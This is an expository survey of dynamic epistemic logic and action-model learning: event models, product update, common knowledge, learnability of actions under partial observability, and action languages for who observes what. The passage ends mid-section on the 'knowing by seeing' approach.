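# Learning what other agents can observe and know

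## What a learner must find out when other agents are present

Agents that share a setting seldom see the same things. When one of them acts, one bystander may watch the whole action, another may notice only that something is going on, and a third may miss it altogether. What each believes afterward depends on what it saw. A newcomer to the setting (for example, a child, a robot, or a player who joins a game halfway through) must therefore learn what actions do, and also what the others observe when actions happen and what they believe as a result. This report calls the newcomer the learner.

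Psychologists study how children and other animals manage this task as part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and to predict their behaviour from these. Logicians and computer scientists have worked on the more abstract question of what a learner must get right. Their main tool is dynamic epistemic logic, a family of logics in which an action turns one model of what agents know into another. It grew out of epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. *Epistemic Logic and Information Update* (Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss, 2009) traces the start of that field to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka.

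### One coin, four cases

A cup stands upside down on a table with a coin under it. Neither Anne nor Bob knows which face is up, and both are aware of that. Anne lifts the cup, sees that the coin shows heads, and puts the cup back. Meanwhile Bob does one of four things:

1. He stands beside her and openly looks too.
2. He sits across the table, where he sees her look but cannot see the coin.
3. He is out of the room, and it does not occur to him that she might look.
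4. He is out of the room, as Anne believes, but he watches in a mirror she does not know about, and he sees the coin.

The example adapts one with players Anne and Bill from *The logic of ontic and epistemic change* (van Ditmarsch and Kooi, 2014). In all four cases the coin shows heads before and after, so a learner who recorded only physical effects would record the same thing each time. Anne also ends up knowing that the coin is heads in every case, but everything else differs between the cases.

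| Case | Does Bob believe it is heads? | What Bob believes about Anne | What Anne believes about Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks too | Yes | She knows it is heads | He knows it is heads |
| 2. Sees her look | No, he cannot tell | She knows which face is up | He cannot tell, but he knows that she can |
| 3. Out of the room | No, he cannot tell | She cannot tell either (false) | He cannot tell, and he thinks that she cannot |
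| 4. Secret mirror | Yes | She knows it is heads and takes him to be ignorant | The same as in case 3 (now false) |

### Possible worlds, event models and product update

A possible world is one complete way things could be, given what an agent can tell. Before Anne lifts the cup, there are two, H (heads) and T (tails). In *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, Bolander (2017) models what agents know with a set of worlds, a label on each world that lists the facts true there, and a relation for each agent that links the worlds the agent cannot tell apart. An agent knows a statement at a world if the statement is true at every world the agent's links lead to from there. Every world is linked to itself, so whatever an agent knows is true.

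At the start, Anne and Bob each have a link between H and T. Neither knows that the coin shows heads, because both still consider T possible.

Uncertainty about what is happening can take the same mathematical form as uncertainty about what is true. Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki put this idea forward in 1998, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016). An event model lists the events an action may consist of and, for each agent, links the events that agent cannot tell apart. Each event has a precondition, which must hold for the event to occur, and a postcondition, which specifies the facts the event changes.

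For case 2, where Bob sees Anne look at the coin but can't see the coin himself, two events are enough. Anne sees heads in one (precondition that the coin shows heads) and tails in the other (precondition that it shows tails). Neither event has a postcondition, because looking doesn't change the coin. Anne has no link between the events because, although she can't predict which will happen, she will know once it has. Bob has a link between them because they look the same to him.

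Product update combines the two models. Its definition has three clauses:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) of an old world w and an event e whose precondition is true at w.
- An agent has a link between (w, e) and (w′, e′) exactly when it had a link between w and w′ and also has one between e and e′.
- The facts at (w, e) are the facts at w, altered by the postcondition of e.

Two worlds and two events make four pairs. The coin does not show tails at H or heads at T, which rules out (H, sees tails) and (T, sees heads). This leaves two new worlds, (H, sees heads), which is the real one, and (T, sees tails). Anne and Bob both had a link between H and T, but only Bob has a link between the events, so only he has one between the new worlds.

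In the table, Anne considers only (H, sees heads) possible, so she knows that it is heads. Bob considers both worlds possible, so he does not know which face is up. He has learned that Anne knows, however, because she knows which face is up in both of those worlds. Before she lifted the cup, he knew that she did not know.

Case 1 uses the same two events without Bob's link. The same pairs survive, but nothing connects them, so Bob knows that the coin shows heads. The event models for looking over Anne's shoulder and sitting across the table differ only in this link, which a learner has to discover.

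An action's physical effects can be uncertain at the same time. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi also describe a version in which Anne uses sleight of hand to make sure the coin ends up tails, while Bill sees her look and thinks she may or may not have done so. Modelling this takes four events, two of which have a postcondition that sets the coin to tails.

### False belief and the event in which nothing happens

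With Bob out of the room, the two events are no longer enough. Bob should still believe that Anne doesn't know which face is up. But every pair that survives the update contains an event in which Anne looks, so she knows which face is up at every new world. Rearranging the links cannot fix this, because it doesn't add a world where she doesn't know.

Van Ditmarsch and Kooi therefore add an event called "skip", in which nothing happens and which can occur at any world. The event of Anne seeing tails is no longer needed, since it did not occur and nobody thinks it did. The links between events must now be arrows. From "sees heads", Anne's arrow leads back to "sees heads", while Bob's leads to "skip". From "skip", both agents' arrows lead only to "skip".

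Three pairs remain: (H, sees heads), (H, skip) and (T, skip). The last two are an exact copy of the model before Anne touched the cup. Bob's arrows from the real world, (H, sees heads), lead only to those two, so he does not consider the real world possible. He believes that nothing has happened and that Anne cannot tell heads from tails.

Bob therefore has a belief rather than knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* lists the usual axioms for knowledge, including that whatever an agent knows is true. Dropping only that axiom gives a formal account of belief.

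The model for case 3 also assumes that it does not occur to Bob that Anne might look. If it does occur to him, his links run both ways between "skip" and the events in which she looks, and he is unsure instead of mistaken. He is outside the same door in both versions, so a learner needs to know more than that Bob was out of the room to tell what he believes. Baltag and his co-authors describe an attitude between these two, in a story where Bao learns the state of a coin behind a closed door and his friend Amina believes that he does not know it but allows that she could be wrong. They model this with two sets of arrows on the same four worlds, one for what she believes and a wider one for what she cannot rule out.

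Modelling the mirror requires one more event, in which Anne and Bob both see heads. The model follows the pattern of the "misleading private announcement" in the *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* entry, where one agent secretly learns that a statement is true while the others believe she has secretly learned that it is false. We keep the whole model for case 3 and add the new event as the one that really occurs. Bob's arrow from the new event leads back to it, and Anne's leads to the old event in which she alone sees heads and Bob suspects nothing. Anne, rather than Bob, now has the false belief, and she does not consider the event that took place possible.

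### When heads becomes common knowledge

In case 1 and in case 4 both Anne and Bob believe that the coin shows heads. The cases still differ, and common knowledge is the concept that separates them. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define it as an endless chain. Write E φ for "everyone knows φ", E² φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. Then

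C φ = E φ ∧ E² φ ∧ E³ φ ∧ …

and φ is common knowledge when every link of the chain holds. Where an agent may be mistaken, E has to mean "everyone believes", and the result is common belief.

Heads becomes common knowledge only in case 1. In cases 2 and 3 it does not, because Bob does not know the face. With the mirror, both agents believe it is heads, but Anne does not believe that Bob does. Bolander's version of the definition is easy to check in a model. A statement is common knowledge at a world if it is true at every world that can be reached from there by following any agent's links for any number of steps. When both look openly, no link leads away from the real world. In case 2, Bob's link leads to a world with tails, so heads is not common knowledge. But Anne knows which face is up at both worlds in that model, so it does become common knowledge that she knows.

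What agents know about each other's knowledge can affect what they are able to work out. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with an old puzzle in which two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that at least one child is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows it. Their father tells them this aloud, then asks whether they know if they are muddy. After both answer "no", each can work out that they are. Telling each child secretly would not have helped them.

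The other standard definition is a fixed point. It characterises common knowledge by an equivalence that logicians call the Mix axiom:

C φ ↔ φ ∧ E C φ

In words, φ is common knowledge if and only if φ is true and everyone knows that φ is common knowledge. This is circular, and it does not by itself single out common knowledge, since a contradiction also satisfies it. Common knowledge is the weakest statement that satisfies it, which the induction axiom guarantees. Case 1 shows why the definition is attractive. Let X be the situation in which Anne and Bob stand together, openly looking at a coin that shows heads. If X holds, the coin shows heads and both of them know that X holds. Every link of the chain follows from this, without either of them having to work through it.

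The two definitions of common knowledge, the chain and the fixed point, agree in the models used here. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) cites a proof that, in a system with finitely many states, some finite number of links is equivalent to the whole chain. It is less certain that the definitions agree for real minds. In *Three views of common knowledge*, Barwise (2016) argues that they are not equivalent, that the assumptions needed to make them so are false of knowledge, and that the fixed point is the better analysis of the ordinary notion. That seems right for the coin, where nobody has a thought with fifty nested clauses. Whether agents can reach common knowledge at all depends on how they observe and communicate.

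### The three things to learn

The learner must therefore find out what the other agents observe, what they believe as a result, and what they believe about each other's observations.

*An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2015) classifies agents by what they observe of an action. A full observer sees the action and its result, a partial observer sees only that the action takes place, and an oblivious agent sees neither. Bob is a full observer when he looks too, a partial observer when he is across the table, and oblivious when he is out of the room. These labels can change. In the paper's example, three agents share a room with a locked box that holds a coin. Agent A wants to find out which face is up and wants B, but not C, to know that she has found out. She plans to distract C, signal B to look at the box, open it and peek. She can make this plan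 only because she knows that whoever is looking at the box will notice her peeking. The learner needs a rule of this kind, called an observation function, which gives what an agent observes in each state.

A learner can use product update to calculate what others believe from what they observed, if the learner has the right event model and knows what they believed beforehand. The calculation assumes that the others draw every conclusion their information supports. Baltag and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not, and describe their agents as idealised. A child across the table may see Anne look and fail to conclude that Anne now knows. The learner also cannot determine what someone observed just from knowing what they believe. Bob may know that the coin is heads because he saw it or because someone shouted it through the door, and Baltag and colleagues point out that their models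 are the same in both cases.

Agents' beliefs about each other's observations are the easiest part to overlook. Under Baral and colleagues' labels, Anne and Bob are both full observers in cases 1 and 4. A learner could therefore label everyone correctly and still miss the mirror's whole effect, which lies in what Anne thinks Bob's label is. Baral and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming, in their language, that agents who observe an action know who else observes it and who does not. That assumption is reasonable in a small lit room but fails wherever someone can watch unseen.

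Logicians normally write all of this down by hand. The *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* entry says that the difficulty in building an event model lies in "determining the exact uncertainty relationships", and *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) says that researchers have developed simpler languages for describing actions because event models are complex. These languages make the work easier for an author who already knows who sees what, but a learner still has to find that out.

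### What the learner has to go on

A learner may be a participant, as Anne is. Halpern and Moses require that what an agent knows at a given time depend only on its local history, which consists of the information it started with and the events it has observed since. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman, 2021) makes this precise for a single learner. The learner takes an action, arrives in a new state, and receives an observation with two parts, the facts it sees to be true and the facts it sees to be false. It does not observe any other facts. For example, an agent standing in a room observes whether the light in that room is on. The learner's data are a sequence of its own actions and observations.

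Anne's sequence is the same in cases 3 and 4: she lifts the cup, sees heads, and does not see Bob. If she has no other information, she cannot tell which case she is in. Cases 1 and 2 are easier because she can see where Bob is and perhaps which way he is looking, but she still has to work out whether the coin is visible from there.

A learner may also be an onlooker, a third person who watches Anne and Bob without taking part. Bolander distinguishes an agent's local model, which marks every world that the agent cannot tell from the actual one, from a global model, which marks only the actual world and is available only to an "omniscient external observer". The onlooker has a local model, whereas the logician who draws the diagrams has a global one. From the corridor, the onlooker may notice the mirror and so tell case 4 from case 3 when Anne cannot, but may be unable to see the coin from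 there. A pure onlooker also cannot lift the cup again with Bob in a different chair to see what changes, which a participant can sometimes do.

In either position, the learner usually has to infer what another agent observes from the circumstances (where Bob stood, whether the door was shut) and from anything Bob later says or does that depends on what he saw. Bolander and colleagues restrict their algorithms to one agent learning about its own actions and its own view. They describe the extension to several agents, where a learner would also draw on what the others observe, as the ultimate goal of their research.

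## Learning what actions do and what the learner itself observes

Learning what an action does is easiest when there are no other agents and the learner can see every relevant fact. A state is then a complete list of which basic facts are true, and each time the learner acts, it sees a transition, which is the pair of states before and after the action. In *Learning Actions Models*, Bolander and Gierasimczuk (2015) asked when such transitions are enough to determine what an action does. Their learner receives an endless stream of transitions that contains no errors and eventually shows everything the action can do. The learner can also try any action in any state. Pulling at a locked door, for example, produces a transition in which nothing changes.

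### One final answer, or answers that settle down

Finite identifiability is the stricter of the two standards of success. The learner watches for as long as it needs, then gives a single answer that it cannot take back and that must be correct whatever stream it received. Under identifiability in the limit, the learner may change its answer any number of times, provided that it eventually reaches a correct one and keeps it. It need not know when this has happened.

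Deterministic actions, which have exactly one result in each state, are finitely identifiable. With finitely many basic facts, there are finitely many states. Once the learner has seen the action tried in every state, it has nothing more to learn about the action, because repeating it in the same state would give the same result.

Actions with an element of chance are not finitely identifiable in general. Bolander and Gierasimczuk give the example of a fake coin that always lands tails. However many tails the learner sees, the coin might be a fair one that has not landed heads yet. A learner that declares the coin fake after a thousand tails would say the same of a fair coin that happened to start with a thousand tails, and it could not correct the mistake later.

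Such actions are still identifiable in the limit, although the learner can never announce that it has finished. At every stage it can guess that the action's only possible results are those it has seen so far. This guess becomes right and stays right once every possible result has turned up, which happens soon for the fake coin but may take longer for a fair one.

### Learning by deleting events

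An agent that learns a fact can discard the possible worlds in which that fact is false. *Learning to Act* (Bolander and Gierasimczuk, 2017) applies the same idea to learning what actions do. The learner starts with an event model that contains every event the action might consist of and deletes each event that an observation refutes.

Their example is a push button and a lamp. The only basic fact is whether the lamp is on, which leaves four possible events:

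- The lamp is off and stays off.
- The lamp is off and comes on.
- The lamp is on and stays on.
- The lamp is on and goes off.

The learner presses the button while the lamp is off, and the lamp comes on, which rules out "off and stays off". The learner presses again and the lamp goes off, which rules out "on and stays on". One event now remains for each starting state, so the learner can stop and report that the button switches the lamp on and off. If the lamp had stayed on at the second press, the two remaining events would have described a button that only turns the lamp on.

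The deletions are justified only because the learner knows beforehand that the button is deterministic. If the lamp might respond at random, one success would not show that the next press would work, and the learner could delete nothing.

Even when actions are deterministic, a learner needs many observations to be certain what an action does. If |P| is the number of basic facts, there are 2^|P| states, so twenty facts give more than a million. If an action's result can depend on the state in any way, the learner needs at least 2^|P| different observations, because the action might do something unusual in the one state it has not tried. A compact description of the action does not reduce this number. For a ten-bit binary counter, one of the 2015 learners ends up with 11 events where a cruder one needs 1,024, but it must still see the counter advance from all 1,024 settings.

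Prior knowledge about the action helps. If the learner knows that the action has the same effect in every state, and it can choose where to try the action, two observations are enough to learn the effect. It tries the action once with every fact false, which reveals what the action makes true, and once with every fact true, which reveals what the action makes false.

Most everyday actions fall between these extremes, because their results depend on a few facts out of many. Bolander and Gierasimczuk prove that if the result depends on at most j facts, the learner can stop once it has seen every combination of values for every set of 2j + 1 facts. For example, a household robot might track 100 basic facts and be learning to use a light switch whose effect depends on just one of them. It can stop once it has seen all eight combinations of values for each of the 161,700 sets of three facts. Each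 observation covers one combination from every set, so the robot can finish long before it has seen all 2^100 states.

### When part of the state is out of sight

None of this works unchanged if the learner sees only part of the state. Bolander and Gierasimczuk pointed out in 2015 that an agent that can never see whether some fact holds cannot learn exactly how an action affects that fact. In 2021, Bolander and colleagues therefore changed the goal to learning as much as anyone with the same view of the setting could.

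They assume a deterministic, noise-free observation function, so the learner always observes the same facts in a given state, and observes them correctly. Most earlier work on learning from partial data instead hid facts at random, with a fresh draw at each visit to a state, so the learner's view had no stable pattern to learn. With a fixed observation function, the learner can discover what it can see and from where.

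The first example has two rooms. A switch in the left room controls a lamp in the right room. The learner always knows which room it is in, but it can see the switch only from the left room and the lamp only from the right. It has two actions, "flip" and "move", and flipping does nothing in the right room.

| What is true | What the learner sees | What its view leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Left room, switch off, lamp off | Left room, switch off | Whether the lamp is on |
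| Left room, switch on, lamp on | Left room, switch on | Whether the lamp is on |
| Right room, switch on, lamp on | Right room, lamp on | Whether the switch is on |
| Right room, switch off, lamp off | Right room, lamp off | Whether the switch is on |

The learner gets only the middle column. From it, the learner can work out which states are compatible with its observation, meaning those in which everything it sees to be true is true and everything it sees to be false is false. In symbols, the set of states compatible with what the learner sees in state s is

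comp(s) = {t : Obs⁺(s) ⊆ t⁺ and Obs⁻(s) ⊆ t⁻}

where Obs⁺(s) and Obs⁻(s) are the facts it observes to be true and to be false in s, and t⁺ and t⁻ are the facts that are true and false in t. In the left room with the switch off, two states are compatible, one with the lamp on and one with the lamp off.

Explicit knowledge is whatever holds in all the compatible states. It is what follows from the present observation alone, without any help from memory.

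The learner of explicit knowledge takes in triples of an observation, an action and the next observation. It sorts them by action and final observation, and builds a group of events for each combination. The precondition of these events is that the learner is in one of the situations that led to that final observation, and knows what it saw there and nothing else. The postconditions set the facts it sees afterward to their observed values. For the facts it does not see, the learner writes one event for each way they could turn out, and links these events.

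When the learner moves from the left room to the right room with the switch on, it sees the lamp lit. It cannot see the switch from there, so it writes two linked events, one in which the switch is now on and one in which it is off. It includes the switch-off event, even though it has just left a switch that was on, because explicit knowledge leaves out memory. The model still correctly predicts that if the learner walks back when the lamp is lit, it will see that the switch is on.

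Bolander and colleagues prove that this method succeeds whenever the learner has seen every possible transition at least once through its own limited view. The event models it produces match the real setting, as seen through the observation function, state for state and transition for transition. Given the learner's current observation and an action, the model predicts what the learner will see next if only one result is possible, and otherwise keeps exactly the possible results.

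### Flip, then move

Starting in the left room with the switch off, the learner can now work out that it does not know whether the lamp is on, that it still won't know after flipping the switch, and that flipping and then moving will put it in front of a lit lamp. It finds the plan "flip, then move" both when the goal is to have the lamp on and know it, and when the goal is only to have the lamp on. For the second goal, flipping would be enough in reality, but the learned model does not guarantee that flipping alone turns on the lamp.

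This is because the learner cannot find out whether flipping alone lights the lamp. The circuit might contain a movement detector as well as the switch, so that the lamp lights only when the switch is on and somebody is in the right room. Every sequence of flips and moves would look the same to the learner with or without the detector. The lamp could also start lit and go out when the learner flips the switch, with each walk between the rooms reversing what the switch does.

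Bolander and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation, by choosing the smallest event models, still would not single out the true wiring here. A person in the learner's position would guess that the switch is an ordinary one, but only because of experience with other lamps. Someone standing in the right room could tell the learner the answer at once, which is one way that other agents make the learner's task easier.

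### Inferring what it never sees

Implicit knowledge adds what the learner can infer from its past actions and its general experience of the setting. In the two-room example, these inferences are not enough to determine the wiring. They are more useful in another of the paper's examples, where a box lights up from inside when it is full and is opaque when it is empty. When the learner first sees the box opaque, it cannot tell whether anything is inside. Once it has seen the full box lit up, it can infer that an opaque box is empty, because it knows that the same state always looks the same. This knowledge is implicit because the learner infers that the box is empty without seeing inside it.

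A door gives a more surprising case. The learner always sees whether the door is closed, which is the fact q. There is one other basic fact, p, which it never sees. Its only action is to knock, and as it knocks it observes

q, q, not-q, q, q, not-q, …

The door starts closed, stays closed after the first knock, opens after the second and closes after the third. The first two knocks were both on a closed door but had different results. The learner knows that the setting is deterministic, so those knocks must have happened in different states. Since q is true in both states, they must differ in p, the only other fact. The learner can therefore conclude that knocking changes p, even though it will never observe p.

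Explicit knowledge is of little use here, because the learner can conclude from it only that a knock on a closed door sometimes opens it. With implicit knowledge, the learner can predict from the start that two knocks will open the door.

To reach such conclusions in general, the learner takes each sequence of actions and observations, which Bolander and colleagues call an observation trace, and guesses a complete state behind every observation. It drops a guess if the same action in the same state would lead to two different results. It then combines its guesses about different traces from the same starting point and drops any contradictory combination. No experiment can tell the remaining models apart, and the learner implicitly knows whatever holds in all of them.

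For the door, a single trace of four knocks is enough to teach the learner all it can find out. At the start, p can be true or false, and after one knock it must have the opposite value. When the door is open, p can again be either. The third knock must return the door to its starting state, since the fourth leaves it closed. The two free choices for p give four models, the only ones that fit everything the learner could ever observe. In two of them p is true when nobody has knocked since the door closed, and in the other two it is false. The learner will never know which model is right, but all four make the same predictions about the door.

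Bolander and colleagues prove that this kind of learning meets the stricter standard. There is always a finite set of traces from which the learner can reach implicit knowledge and be certain that it has.

### How much experience is enough

Seeing each transition once is enough for explicit knowledge. The two rooms have four states and two actions, so there are eight transitions to see, including the failed attempts to flip the switch from the wrong room.

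Implicit knowledge requires far more data. Bolander and colleagues prove that the learner has enough data if it has seen every trace of 2^(2|P|) actions from the starting state. Their proof runs two candidate models side by side and tracks the pair of states they are in. Each model has at most 2^|P| states, so there are at most 2^(2|P|) pairs. If the models ever lead to different observations, they do so on some path that never repeats a pair, and such a path cannot be longer than the number of pairs.

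With three facts, each trace is 64 actions long. With two possible actions at each step, there are 2^64 traces, or about 18 billion billion, even for a setting as simple as two rooms and a lamp.

This amount of data is sufficient but not necessary. For the door, the bound is 16 knocks, but four are enough. A standard argument about finite automata lowers the bound for every setting. We can pool the states of the two models, which gives at most 16 states when there are three facts, and group them by what the learner sees in them. We then split any group whose members lead to different groups under the same action, and repeat until nothing splits. Unless all the states look alike, there are at least two groups at the start and at most 16 at the end, so 14 rounds suffice. Any difference between the models must therefore show within 14 actions, which leaves 2^14, or 16,384, traces.

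The improvement does not last as settings grow. With four facts and two actions, the same argument gives traces of 30 actions, and there are more than a billion such traces. Exact learning by this method is practical only for very small settings, or for a learner that already knows a lot when it starts.

The traces must also all begin in the same state. A teacher could supply such traces, but a learner exploring by itself has to return to that state each time and recognise it. It may also get stuck in a state that no action leads out of. Bolander and colleagues suggest allowing restarts, as researchers do in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error.

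### Guarantees for larger settings

The learners described so far treat every basic fact separately, so what they learn about one door doesn't carry over to another. Researchers in automated planning avoid this with rules that apply to any objects of the right kind. In STRIPS, a classic language for planning problems, one rule for moving from cell c to cell c′ covers every pair of neighbouring cells. Work in 2025 and 2026 produced guarantees for learning such rules from incomplete data.

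Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner (2025), in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, start with the sliding-tile puzzle. The learner sees where the tiles are and whether each move was up, down, left or right. It isn't told which tile moved or where the blank is. Their algorithm, SYNTH, searches for descriptions that uniquely identify the missing objects, such as the tile on a certain side of the blank. They prove that SYNTH is correct and complete for a restricted class of hidden models.

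SYNTH needs to observe every kind of fact used in its rules. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) relaxes this requirement. In one of its examples, an agent moves around a grid and delivers packages. The learner sees only a list of actions, such as "move to this cell", "pick up this package" and "drop", and no states. From this list, it can work out that the state includes the agent's position, the location of each package and which package the agent is holding.

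It does this by testing hypotheses about hidden facts. For example, it might hypothesize that a fact about a cell becomes true when the agent moves there and false when the agent leaves. It keeps a hypothesis that never requires the fact to be both true and false at the same point in a trace. This resembles the reasoning about the door, where a pattern in the learner's experience also revealed a fact it could not see.

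Gösgens and colleagues prove three results of this kind. In one the learner sees no facts about the state, in another it sees all facts of certain kinds, and in the third it sees some facts only locally. Local observation is the most realistic of the three for an agent in the world. The delivery agent might see a package only when it is standing in the same cell, for example. The guarantees hold under the following conditions:

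- No action makes a fact true that is already true, or false that is already false.
- It is always possible to get back to the starting state.
- The hidden parts of the model do not depend on one another in a circle, so the learner can work them out one at a time.

Under these conditions, some finite set of traces is enough for the algorithm to learn a model that allows exactly the same sequences of actions as the true one. Checking a hypothesis about a hidden fact takes time that grows only polynomially with the length of the traces. The rules also apply to grids and packages the learner has not seen. In these respects, the results go well beyond those of the 2021 learner.

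They do not replace it, because the algorithm of Gösgens and colleagues receives a list of the kinds of fact it can observe. The learner in the two rooms starts without such a list and discovers that the lamp is visible only from the room on the right. Learning what it can observe is the more relevant skill for a learner that must eventually work out what other agents can see.

Other researchers give up exactness to handle messier data. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from camera images in which part of the scene may be hidden, such as a robot's gripper just after it has picked up a block. The method assigns probabilities to the ways each action might involve each kind of fact, and uses later images and a full description of the final state to fill the gaps. The researchers compared it with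 an earlier method, ROSAME-I, on six planning problems. When parts of the images were hidden, the new method more consistently recovered the preconditions and effects that matter. Results were mixed when they scored every possible pairing of an action with a kind of fact. The method does not guarantee that the learned model is right.

### What goes wrong when Bob is behind the door

Suppose that Bob, rather than a mechanism, opens the door. He is behind it and opens it when he decides that somebody is really there. Several of the assumptions behind the exact results then fail.

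The first assumption to fail is determinism. Bob may open the door after two knocks today and after five tomorrow. If his behaviour is partly random, the learner has the same problem as with the fake coin, and no number of knocks will make it certain what knocking does.

The learner could conclude that p explained why the second knock had a different result from the first because it knew there were only two basic facts, which left p as the only possible explanation. It can't save determinism in the same way by treating Bob's state of mind as a hidden fact, because nobody can give the learner a complete list of the things Bob might have in mind. The list would have to include what he believes about the learner, what he believes the learner believes about him, and so on. Each fact added to the list also more than squares the number of traces the learner needs, even on the lower bound.

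If what Bob remembers is part of the state, the learner also can't return to its starting state. It can close the door and walk back to where it stood, but it can't make Bob forget that somebody knocked. The exact learner of implicit knowledge needs many traces from the same starting state, and Gösgens and colleagues assume that the starting state can always be reached, so neither condition holds here.

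The most serious problem is that the learner's data contain only its own observations. The learner in the two rooms could discover the limits of its view because each observation came with a record of which facts it had seen. It gets no such record of what Bob has seen, just as Anne got none when he watched her in the mirror.

Bolander and Gierasimczuk listed settings with several agents as future work in 2017. These settings were still future work in the 2021 paper, and the later learners described above do not address them. One version of the delivery example has several agents, but its model represents where they are and what they carry and cannot represent what they see or know.

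Bolander and colleagues write that learning even what others explicitly know is hard, because it requires knowing what those others are observing and how. They expect this to be manageable sometimes among cooperating agents, who can attend to something together or tell each other what they see. They call the problem "highly non-trivial" when agents communicate imperfectly or do not cooperate.

The single-agent results are still useful for learning about other agents. A learner that knows what it can see from a given place also knows what another agent could see from there, if that agent's senses are like its own. Bolander and colleagues illustrate this with a guest in a borrowed summer house who realises what the next guest will be unable to see.

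## Narrowing the possible patterns of who observes what

Suppose that Anne lifts the cup again, this time with three other people nearby, and a newcomer wants to know what each of them observes. Each may be a full, partial or oblivious observer, depending on facts such as whether the lamp is on and whether the door is open. With k yes-or-no facts there are 2^k states. The complete answer is a table with a row for each state, a column for each agent, and one of three labels in each cell. With n agents, the number of ways to fill in the table is

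3^(n·2^k)

For three agents and four facts, the table has 48 cells, and there are 3^48, or about 8 × 10^22, ways to fill them.

This number would not be a problem if the learner could see the labels, because it could watch the action once in each of the 16 states and record them. But its evidence about the labels is indirect and usually fits many tables, so it needs some way to rule out most tables in advance.

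The table also leaves out what the agents believe about each other's labels. If each of the three agents has a definite opinion about what each of the other two would observe in every state, the table needs six more entries per state. The number of patterns then rises to 3^144, or about 5 × 10^68, and including opinions about opinions would raise it further.

### Ways to write down a pattern

A learner can find only the patterns that its language can express, and event models are the most permissive choice of language. An event model with n agents and m events has n·m² places where an arrow may or may not go. The model of the secret mirror has two agents and three events, so it is one of 2^18, or 262,144, ways to place the arrows. The number of events is unlimited, so the number of candidate models is too.

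An event model also describes a single occasion. Baral and colleagues criticize earlier work on these models for not connecting what agents observe of an action to the state of the world. A learner that finds the right model for when Bob sits across the table learns nothing about what he would observe standing beside Anne, because the model does not represent his position.

The language that Baral and colleagues developed belongs to a family called mA∗, which makes this connection with two kinds of statement:

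- Bob observes the lifting if he is beside Anne.
- Bob is aware of the lifting if he is across the table.

Bob is a full observer if the first condition holds and a partial observer if the second does. If neither holds, he is oblivious by default, as Burigana, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) explain in *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP*. The same two statements cover every occasion, and if someone moves Bob's chair, his label changes too.

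These statements do not shorten the list of possible tables. A condition can combine facts in any way, so every one of the 3^48 tables can be described by some set of statements. The list gets shorter if we consider only short conditions. If an agent's label depends on at most one of the four facts, there are 27 possibilities for that agent. Three of them give the same label in every state. The other 24 come from choosing one of the four facts and then one of the six ways to assign different labels to its two values. For three agents, this leaves 27³, or 19,683, patterns.

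Far fewer observations are then needed. If the learner could somehow find out the labels, it would need to see the action in five states instead of 16. These are the state in which all four facts are false and the four states in which exactly one is false. They are enough because any two facts take all four combinations of values across them, and two different one-fact rules must disagree on at least one combination. Real vision is seldom this simple. To see the coin, Bob may need the lamp on, his eyes on the table and nobody in the way, which is already three facts.

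### Getting the mirror right

The original mA∗ cannot express the secret mirror. Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues, in *Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability* (2024), show why with a variant of a well-known story from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket, leaves the room and secretly watches from outside. Anne, who thinks nobody is watching, moves the marble to a box. The statement "Sally observes the move if she is watching" is correct, but mA∗ checks the condition only in the real world, where Sally is watching, and then treats her as a full observer in every world that anyone considers possible. As a result, the model wrongly gives Anne the belief that Sally knows the marble is in the box, even though Anne thinks nobody is watching.

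Buckingham and colleagues keep the statements and check them separately in each world. Their event model has one version of the action for each combination of observers, plus an event in which nothing happens. If an agent observes the action in a given version, that agent's arrows lead from it to versions of the action. If the agent is oblivious, they lead to the event in which nothing happens.

Before Anne moves the marble, there are two worlds, one in which Sally is watching and one in which she is not. The first is real, but Anne considers only the second possible. After the move, Anne's arrow from the real world leads to a world in which she has moved the marble unseen. From there, Sally's arrow leads to a world in which the marble is still in the basket. So Sally knows that the marble is in the box, while Anne believes that Sally thinks it is in the basket. The coin example works the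 same way, with Anne mistaken about whether Bob is at the mirror. So does the paper's second example, in which B has bugged A's phone without A knowing.

This repair means a learner has less to learn. Anne's false belief about what Bob observes comes from a false belief about where he is, combined with a correct rule about what people can see from a given place. The learner therefore needs only one rule for what Bob observes and Anne's beliefs about the facts in that rule, rather than a separate table of her beliefs about what he observes.

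This approach requires everyone to use the same rule. If Anne knows that Bob is at the mirror but wrongly thinks the glass is too dirty to see through, the learner has to add a fact about the glass, and each added fact doubles the number of rows in the table. Buckingham and colleagues also leave agents who are unsure whether an action took place to future work, so their version cannot represent Bob standing in the corridor and wondering whether it did.

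Edge-conditioned event models are another way to get the same result. Bolander introduced them in 2018, according to Buckingham and colleagues, and Pham and others applied them to mA∗ in 2022. Each arrow has a condition, and an agent has the arrow only in worlds where the condition holds. The example of Sally and the marble then needs only two events, the move and nothing happening. An ordinary event model is the special case in which the conditions never vary, so this language still allows all the earlier patterns. Its advantage is that a small model can cover many occasions.

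### Knowing by seeing

The languages described so far assign labels to agents. Another approach starts from what each agent can see and derives the rest. *What you get is what you see* (2019) introduced it with the slogan "What you know is what you see", and Hu (2025), in *Seen Is Believing*, extended it from knowledge to belief. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, set out the rules. For knowledge, the rule is

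K_i φ ↔ φ ∧ S_i φ

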